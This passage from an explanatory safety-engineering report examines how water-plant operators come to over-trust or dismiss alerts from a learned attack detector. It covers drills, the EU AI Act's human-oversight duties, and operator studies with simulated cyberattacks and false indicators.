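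The security team's workload depends more on the false-alarm rate. If an analyst needs an hour for each unexplained alert, the team spends less than two hours a week on them before the summer and 17 hours a week during it. The plant might then let the team handle alerts together when they share an obvious cause, such as high demand. The operator would still need a sample for each alert, because an attacker can wait for a hot week to strike.

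Under the rule for alerts, the operator may leave a harmful dose unchanged for 40 minutes while waiting for the result. Acting on the alert alone would avoid that delay, but it would nearly always stop correct dosing. The operator should be free to act sooner if independent evidence supports the alert, such as an unusual drop in the level of the disinfectant storage tank.

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in settings such as plants. That would include letting a model decide which alerts to dismiss in order to save time.

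Staff can stop taking the check seriously and do it only out of habit. If attacks last about six hours, one attack hour in 10,000 means roughly one attack every seven years. A technician could take thousands of samples without finding a bad one, which closely matches Harrington's template of a controller who skips a check because it rarely finds an error. On a cold night the technician might write down yesterday's figure, or the operator might type "normal" before the phone rings.

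A tick-box makes it easy to record a test without doing it. The procedure should instead require the technician to record the measured value and the time, and the shift manager should compare these entries each week with the readings stored in the portable meter. Once a month, the manager could also give the technician a sample with a known concentration outside the limits, so that a report of a normal value would show that the technician had not done the test.

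### Training, planted alerts and feedback

Training can correct mistaken beliefs that experience does not. The constraint should specify what an operator must be able to do, because attending a course is weak evidence of ability. For example, it could read: *Before working alone, and every six months afterwards, each operator must explain what the detector does not cover, respond to a simulated attack that the detector misses, and run the dosing by hand under supervision.* Practising manual dosing addresses the loss of skill that concerns CISA and its partners. They add that involving people in decisions helps to keep them trained for an emergency.

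Kim and colleagues' findings and the NTSB's report on the California pipeline leak both suggest that preparation matters, but neither establishes how much training is enough or how long its effects last.

Drills with planted alerts could give operators practice they almost never get from real attacks. Similarly, software in airport X-ray machines inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags, then displays a message that the weapon was inserted. At the water plant, one planted alert a month would give each of the five operators two or three a year, compared with about one true alert every six years. With these drills, roughly one in eight alerts before the summer would be either planted or true.

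The comparison with airports is loose, because a screener looks at bag after bag and expects to find something, while an operator has a plant to run and sees an alert once or twice a week. Drills also give operators another reason to dismiss a true alert, since they may assume it is the monthly test.

The plant can reduce this risk by requiring the same response to every alert. The operator does not learn that an alert was planted until the sample result arrives. The shift manager keeps the drill schedule on paper so that an intruder on the network cannot time an attack for a drill. The manager also cancels the drill if the operator is dealing with a real problem.

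Planted alerts exercise operators' compliance with alarms but not their reliance on the detector's silence. To exercise reliance, the manager can use the monthly sample bottle when the detector is silent and the sensor reads normal. The technician phones in a bad result, and the operator has to decide whether to believe it. The manager should sit beside the operator and stop the exercise before anyone changes the real dose.

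Operators also need to know how past alerts turned out. Within a week, the control engineer should tell every shift whether each alert was caused by tampering, a known harmless cause or a drill, or remains unexplained. CISA and its partners recommend regular review sessions that include operators and vendors, and these would be a good place to discuss unexplained alerts.

Accurate feedback alone may not be enough. In some experiments, people matched their responses to how often alerts were right. If operators do the same, a monthly report of seven harmless alerts could discourage them from ordering samples. The report should therefore show the time spent on samples beside the harm from a missed overdose, and include the drills in which ordering a sample was the right response.

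### Oversight under the EU AI Act

A plant in the European Union may eventually have legal duties regarding human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

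Article 26 requires the deployer, here the water company, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that work.

These duties fit one scenario better than the other. "Automation bias" describes the operator who trusts a silent detector, although an empty alert list is only loosely an output. Article 14 does not name the opposite problem, in which an operator disbelieves a noisy detector, and it expressly protects the power to disregard an output. "Remain aware", like "remain vigilant", specifies no trigger, time limit or independent evidence, so a company would still have to write the constraints itself.

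The duties do not yet apply to critical infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and moved the start date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation did not rewrite Articles 14 or 26.

According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, systems in use before the new date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The water plant would need legal advice on whether it counts as a public authority and whether retraining the detector is a significant change.

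The category is also narrow. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, before the amendment. As McCann FitzGerald summarises them, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it serves as a safety component, it helps to run a listed service such as water or electricity, and its deployer is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same detector at a utility without that designation would fall outside the category, as would a system used solely for cybersecurity.

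It is hard to tell whether a learned detector counts as high-risk under the AI Act, because one in a grid control room could match both the high-risk and the non-high-risk examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*. The high-risk examples include a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. The non-high-risk examples include a system that detects such anomalies so that a human operator can check them.

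Another exclusion covers a system that warns a grid control centre of possible outages. The AI Act Service Desk notes that a wrong warning creates no outage by itself. From an STPA point of view this reasoning is weak, because a wrong or missing warning could still lead the operator to an unsafe control action.

The amended Act may leave room for that objection. Under the European Union regulation, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The water plant's detector fit that description poorly while operators took a sample every shift. Once they stopped sampling because they trusted it, its failure could leave people drinking under-treated water for hours. It is uncertain whether a regulator would consider the operators' habits, because the definition of a safety function depends on the purpose the provider intended.

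All providers and deployers of AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the 2026 amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A water company could arguably comply by running a general course on AI, even if none of its operators had ever practised responding to a missed attack.

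## Testing the scenarios and constraints with operators

An engineer can confirm on a test system that the water plant's display marks a normal disinfectant reading "unconfirmed" after an alert, but an operator might still close the alert without ordering a hand sample. A test with operators has to show whether they dismiss alerts when the mark is missing, as the loss scenario assumes, and whether they stop doing so when it is present. If operators order samples even with the old display, a good result with the new one doesn't show that the mark made a difference.

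The analyst first walks through the scenario with operators, then runs it in a simulator with and without the constraint, and then compares the results with the plant's log of real alerts.

### Walking through the scenario

A walkthrough takes an afternoon and requires no equipment. The analyst takes an operator through the night of the overdose one hour at a time, showing only what the screens would have shown. At each decision, the analyst asks what the operator would look at, what they think is happening and what they would do next. The analyst doesn't reveal the attack until the end, because an operator who knows about it will order a sample.

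Operators' answers can correct a scenario with little effort. An operator might mention that the portable meter is locked in the laboratory at night, which the control structure does not show. Operators can also help decide which scenarios are worth testing in a simulator. Simone, Bortolini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Hardware-in-the-Loop simulations*, listed 90 unsafe control actions for an experimental plant, and its operators helped them cut the list to the 65 that were reasonable in practice. Operators know normal work better than they know attackers, so the analyst should keep the rejected entries and the reasons for rejecting them.

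A walkthrough records what operators expect to do, so the analyst has to put them in front of a working display to learn what they actually do.

### What to measure

Six measures cover most trust scenarios.

| Measure | At the water plant | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Time from the first wrong dose until the operator orders a sample or corrects the dose | Operators who never notice have no detection time, so an average that omits them looks too good |
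| Hand checks made | Samples ordered per shift, counted separately for silence and for alerts | A routine sample that happens to coincide with the attack looks like detection |
| True alerts dismissed | True alerts closed without a sample | Each person sees very few |
| False alerts acted on | False alerts followed by a sample, and those followed by a change in dosing | The sample is the right response, while changing a correct dose is harmful |
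| Workload | A questionnaire after the session | People may misread the scales |
| Stated trust | A rating of how far the operator trusts the detector | It may not match how often the operator checks |

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often average the six answers.

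Eye tracking can also record where people look. In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) combined it with measures of trust and workload in a flight simulator. But a person can look at a false reading and believe it, so an analyst still needs to see what the person does next.

### Two nuclear operators and false indicators

In a pilot run by Sandia and Idaho National Laboratories, Adams and colleagues recruited two licensed nuclear operators, one to supervise and one to work the controls, for three days in Idaho's simulated control room. The operators had 60 years of combined experience and completed ten scenarios, according to the researchers' presentation.

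Six of the scenarios involved a leak of reactor coolant. In three of these, two valves opened that should have stayed shut, and in the other three a relief valve stuck open. For each kind of leak, the indicators were accurate in one scenario and falsely showed normal conditions in two. Unrelated faults in other scenarios made it harder for the operators to anticipate the leaks.

The researchers expected false indicators to make the plant less safe, raise the operators' workload and lower their ratings of their own performance. The results didn't support this: the reactor core had enough cooling in every scenario, and the ratings did not differ significantly. In the scenarios with the opened valves, the operators reported more work and worse performance when the indicators were truthful, but they ran that version first, while they were still struggling to find the right panels.

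Before anyone told the two operators about the falsified indicators, they said that the indicators had been odd in a few scenarios, and joked that one "could be a cyber-attack". They also said that some readings did not fit their control actions. One scenario reminded them of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident on which the researchers had based the stuck relief valve.

The operators did not consider it their job to find out what was wrong. On the first day they tried to diagnose each problem, but later they just followed the procedures, as they said they would at work, where diagnosis waits until the plant is stable. Adams and colleagues therefore suggest that future studies try to mislead operators into choosing the wrong procedure. This is also worth testing at the water plant, where an operator might suspect a reading and still follow a rule that relies on it.

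Testing one crew can show that experienced operators are able to notice false indicators, and can expose faults in the test, but one crew is far too small a sample to estimate how often operators would cope. Even if the four scenarios with false indicators counted as four independent successes, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate would be 53 percent. They were not independent, because the same two people faced all four. According to the simulator's logs, automatic safety systems also sometimes acted before the operators did, so the safe outcomes can't be used to measure how much the operators contributed. A test at the water plant should score the operator's actions separately from the state of the water.

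Adams and colleagues recommend that later studies use crews of at least three operators, include a full day of practice, have an experimenter play a colleague elsewhere in the plant, and use recruitment material that does not hint at the study's purpose.

### STPA-Sec scenarios run with people

Simone and colleagues tested two loss scenarios from their STPA-Sec analysis with eight people. Their plant, at a university in Ancona, uses water and air to imitate oil and gas extraction. In one scenario a falsified sensor reading shows too little water in a tank, and in the other it shows too little pressure. The automatic controller then closes the wrong valve. The operator has to notice, switch off the controller and shut the plant down. Whenever conditions became dangerous, the plant shut itself down and a computer model simulated the rest of the run.

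Three participants had worked at the plant for more than a year, and five had not.

| Falsified reading | Average detection time, experts | Average detection time, novices |
|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 262 seconds | 434 seconds |
| Tank pressure | 238 seconds | 289 seconds |

After detecting the problem, the two groups took almost exactly the same time to restore the plant. The experts often detected a fault by comparing several sources that the operator's panel did not show, and the researchers suggest building these comparisons into the display.

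The averages come from 500 simulated runs that recombined the participants' recorded behaviour. For the tank-level scenario, the study reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹²⁰ for the difference in detection time. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were the same. This one is so small because it was calculated from the 500 runs, and a computer can generate any number of runs. A ranking of three people against five can occur in 56 ways, so even if every expert had been faster than every novice, the lowest possible p-value from a two-sided rank test on the participants themselves would be 2/56, or 0.036.

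The study's more useful lesson for test design is that the pass limit for detection time should be set at the point where delay starts to do damage, rather than at a round number. In the pressure scenario, the plant's water output was clearly lower when novices took longer than about 350 seconds to detect the problem.

### Alarm, procedure and AI support at a formaldehyde plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) report a much larger experiment, which compared kinds of support for operators during ordinary plant faults. They divided 92 people into four groups of 23 at a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. The first group had paper procedures and an unfiltered alarm list. The second had a list without the less critical alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth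 also had an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and recommended steps.

Every participant faced three faults. Two affected the pressure in a methanol tank, and the third threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The analysis covered 87 participants and compared each group with the one before it.

| Support added | Tank faults | Overheating reactor |
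|---|---|---|
| Filtered alarms | Fewer alarms in one scenario (p = 0.033) | Fewer errors (p = 0.034) |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response in one scenario (p = 0.029) | Fewer alarms acknowledged (p = 0.005) |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, and fewer alarms, in both scenarios (p below 0.01) | More alarms acknowledged (p = 0.018), but no significant change in errors |

The AI advice had the clearest benefit, but only for the simpler faults. It did not significantly reduce the error rate in any scenario. The results for filtered alarms and on-screen procedures are weaker than they look, because the researchers made about 30 comparisons for each pair of groups. At the usual threshold of 0.05, one or two would appear significant by chance.

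*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper with 48 participants, compares people with and without the AI advice in more detail. It appears to use much of the same data, so it does not count as a replication. With the advice, the average time to take manual control fell from 276 to 107 seconds for the first tank fault, from 267 to 63 seconds for the second, and from 190 to 117 seconds for the overheating reactor, though the reactor difference was not significant.

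The researchers measured situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of the plant's present and likely future state. The participants with AI advice, who were faster, showed significantly lower awareness when questioned during the scenario, but a questionnaire after each scenario showed no significant difference between the groups. The researchers suggest that over-reliance on the advice may be a reason for the lower awareness.

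Its abstract says that the AI reduced workload, but the overall workload index did not differ significantly between the groups. Frustration did fall.

Given these results, a plant that recorded only reaction times would approve the AI system, and one that relied on a questionnaire afterwards would miss the loss of awareness. The experiment did not include an attack, and its scenarios did not test what happened when the AI missed a fault, which is when lower awareness would probably matter most. A test of a learned detector therefore needs at least one session in which the detector raises no alarm during an attack.

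### Faults and attacks in the Rancor simulator

Operators at the water plant must distinguish attacks from leaking pipes and worn sensors, so a good test should include both attacks and these faults. Idaho National Laboratory planned a test with Rancor, a simplified nuclear plant simulator that people without operating experience can learn to use. *Cyberattack Scenarios for the Rancor Microworld Simulator* (Makrakis, 2022) describes attacks that falsify the operator's display, change plant settings or begin at a preset time. The project also included a "Detection Engine" designed for operators.

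The laboratory and a university partner scheduled a study for autumn 2022 to learn whether participants could tell a regular fault from a cyber incident, and how they used the Detection Engine and computer-based procedures while returning the plant to normal. This design is the closest of the studies described here to what the water plant needs, but no results appear to have been published.

### Students as operators

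Researchers use students because licensed operators are scarce and expensive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has examined the extent to which students can substitute for operators. *Novices as models of expert operators* reviews three experiments in which students did simplified versions of control-room tasks on a simplified interface. These tasks placed mental demands on the students comparable to those that experts faced. The paper concludes that students can help identify safety concerns related to workload.

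That conclusion has a limit. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)* explains that the NRC's student experiments used tasks based on rules and practised skills, because students lack the knowledge for other kinds of task (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023). The tasks were checking equipment, detecting changes and carrying out instructions. Detecting changes was always the hardest and produced the highest workload.

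At the water plant, students could take part in a test of whether people notice "not checked" on the screen and then order a sample as the procedure requires. They would be poor substitutes for an operator deciding whether to believe a 25-centimetre drop in the disinfectant tank or a normal sensor reading, and they have no experience with the detector. The NRC's comparison concerned workload and does not establish that students come to trust or distrust a machine as operators do.

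### Expecting an attack

Even real operators may behave unusually in a test. Four of the ten scenarios in the nuclear pilot had false indicators, whereas the water plant's operators face an attack in one hour out of 10,000. An operator who has seen one attack in a simulator will look for the next and check more than on a normal shift, which makes a silent detector appear less dangerous than it is.

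The plant can reduce the problem by giving each person only one attack, late in a long and otherwise ordinary session. The invitation can truthfully describe the session as a trial of new screens, without mentioning security. Even with both steps, attacks would be far more frequent than in real operation. At the real rate, a participant would have to spend 10,000 hours in the simulator to experience, on average, one hour of attack.

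Trust is harder to reproduce, because a session of an hour or a day cannot recreate the seven weeks it took the operators in the noisy summer to stop ordering samples. Giving participants 50 false alerts in an hour would teach them something about the detector, but it would also turn an occasional interruption into their main task. Recruiting operators who have already worked with the detector for months is better, because they bring their habits with them. Another option is to plant alerts during real shifts, as in the monthly drills, and use the responses as test data.

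### Comparing the results with real alerts

The plant's records show how operators behave outside experiments. For each alert, the analyst needs the time it appeared, the time someone opened it, whether and when the operator ordered a sample, the sample's result, and the cause of the alert if anyone found one. For periods without alerts, the analyst counts the samples taken per shift.

Almost all the recorded alerts will be false, but if operators cannot tell them from true ones, their responses are a fair guide to how they would respond to a true alert. Suppose that eight of ten operators order a sample in the simulator with the old display, but the log shows that no sample was ordered after any of the latest week's 17 alerts. The simulator has probably made people more careful, and the analyst should not use its result to dismiss the scenario.

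Many plants would have to improve their records first. Amazu and colleagues note that control systems log manual interventions but companies rarely analyse them, and that the way a company records its data can make it difficult to extract measures of behaviour. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Evaluation of the Water Quality Monitoring Component of the Cincinnati Contamination Warning* (2015), operators at Cincinnati's water utility used to receive alerts when water quality left its accepted range, but had no formal procedure for investigating them promptly. A log from such a period might record when an alert arrived but not what anyone did about it.

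Cincinnati later tested the first full-scale system for detecting contamination in a water network. *Optimizing alert occurrence in the Cincinnati contamination warning system* reports that alerts requiring investigation held steady at about one a day in the last six months of a two-year evaluation. That is about four times the water plant's rate before the summer and less than half its summer rate. If a plant tested its operators while the alert rate was still settling, the results could no longer apply a year later.

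### A test plan for one constraint

Take the "unconfirmed" mark on the disinfectant reading, which is supposed to make operators order a sample before they close an alert.

The water plant has only five operators, so it recruits 20 from its own staff and from neighbouring utilities with the same detector. All have worked with the detector for at least six months, including a period of frequent false alerts. The analyst assigns ten at random to the old display and ten to a display that differs only by the mark. Both groups use the old procedure, which lets operators decide whether to take a sample. If one group also had a rule requiring a sample, nobody could tell whether the rule or the mark had changed its behaviour.

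Each operator works one simulated eight-hour shift, with ordinary alarms and phone calls. A member of the test team plays the technician. The detector raises two false alerts in the first six hours. In the seventh hour an attacker starts an overdose, but the disinfectant reading stays normal, and the detector raises a true alert worded like the false ones.

The team writes down the criteria before the first session:

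| Measure | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Sample ordered within ten minutes of the true alert | At least nine of ten operators with the mark, and at most three of ten without it |
| Correct dosing stopped because of a false alert | No operator with the mark |
| Response to ordinary alarms | Median no more than one minute slower with the mark |
| Workload and stated trust | Recorded to help explain the result, with no pass mark |

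If the mark made no difference, the two groups would meet the first criterion by chance in fewer than one test in 300, whatever their shared rate of ordering samples. They would meet it in about 90 percent of tests if the mark raised the true rate to 95 percent and operators without the mark ordered samples after two alerts in 18, as in the fifth week of the summer.

A test with ten people per group is still coarse. A mark that raised the rate only to 80 percent would meet the criterion more than a third of the time, even though operators would ignore one true alert in five. A pass should therefore allow the plant to install the mark but require it to keep measuring. A normal quarter has about 22 false alerts, and the plant could require samples after at least 20 of them.

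If more than three operators without the mark order a sample, the test has not reproduced the scenario. The operators may behave better than the analyst assumed, or the simulator may have made them more wary. The log can help the analyst tell which. Lowering the standard after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

The plan tests whether operators comply with a true alert. It provides no evidence about the underdose, which the plant would need to test in a separate session with a silent detector.

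### When to reopen the analysis

The test results apply only to the detector, threshold and approximate alert rate used in the test. Plant staff should decide in advance which changes would make the results out of date.

After every detector update, the control engineer replays the recorded attacks through the old and new versions. If the new version misses a kind of attack that the old one caught, the analyst reopens the silent-detector scenarios, even if the average hit rate has improved. Operators may still be relying on what they learned about the old version. An update that changes the wording of alerts or their explanations requires a new test with operators, because it changes the feedback they act on. If the update lets the detector control equipment, the analyst must revisit the control structure. A minor repair that leaves every replayed alert unchanged needs only a note in the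 record.

When the engineer retunes the threshold, the analyst should recalculate the hit and false-alarm rates. The analyst should repeat the operator test if the expected number of alerts is less than half or more than twice the number participants were used to.

The alert rate can also change when nobody has changed the detector, as it did that summer. At the original false-alarm rate, the detector would produce an average of between six and seven alerts in four weeks. If its errors are independent, 14 or more alerts would occur by chance in about 1 percent of four-week periods, and fewer than two would occur in about another 1 percent. Analysts should reopen the analysis in either case. Operators will welcome a sudden drop in alerts, but it may mean that the detector has lost part of its data or that someone has muted it.

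A drop in the number of hand samples, like the one before the underdose, is reason enough to reopen the analysis, even if the detector and its alert rate have not changed.
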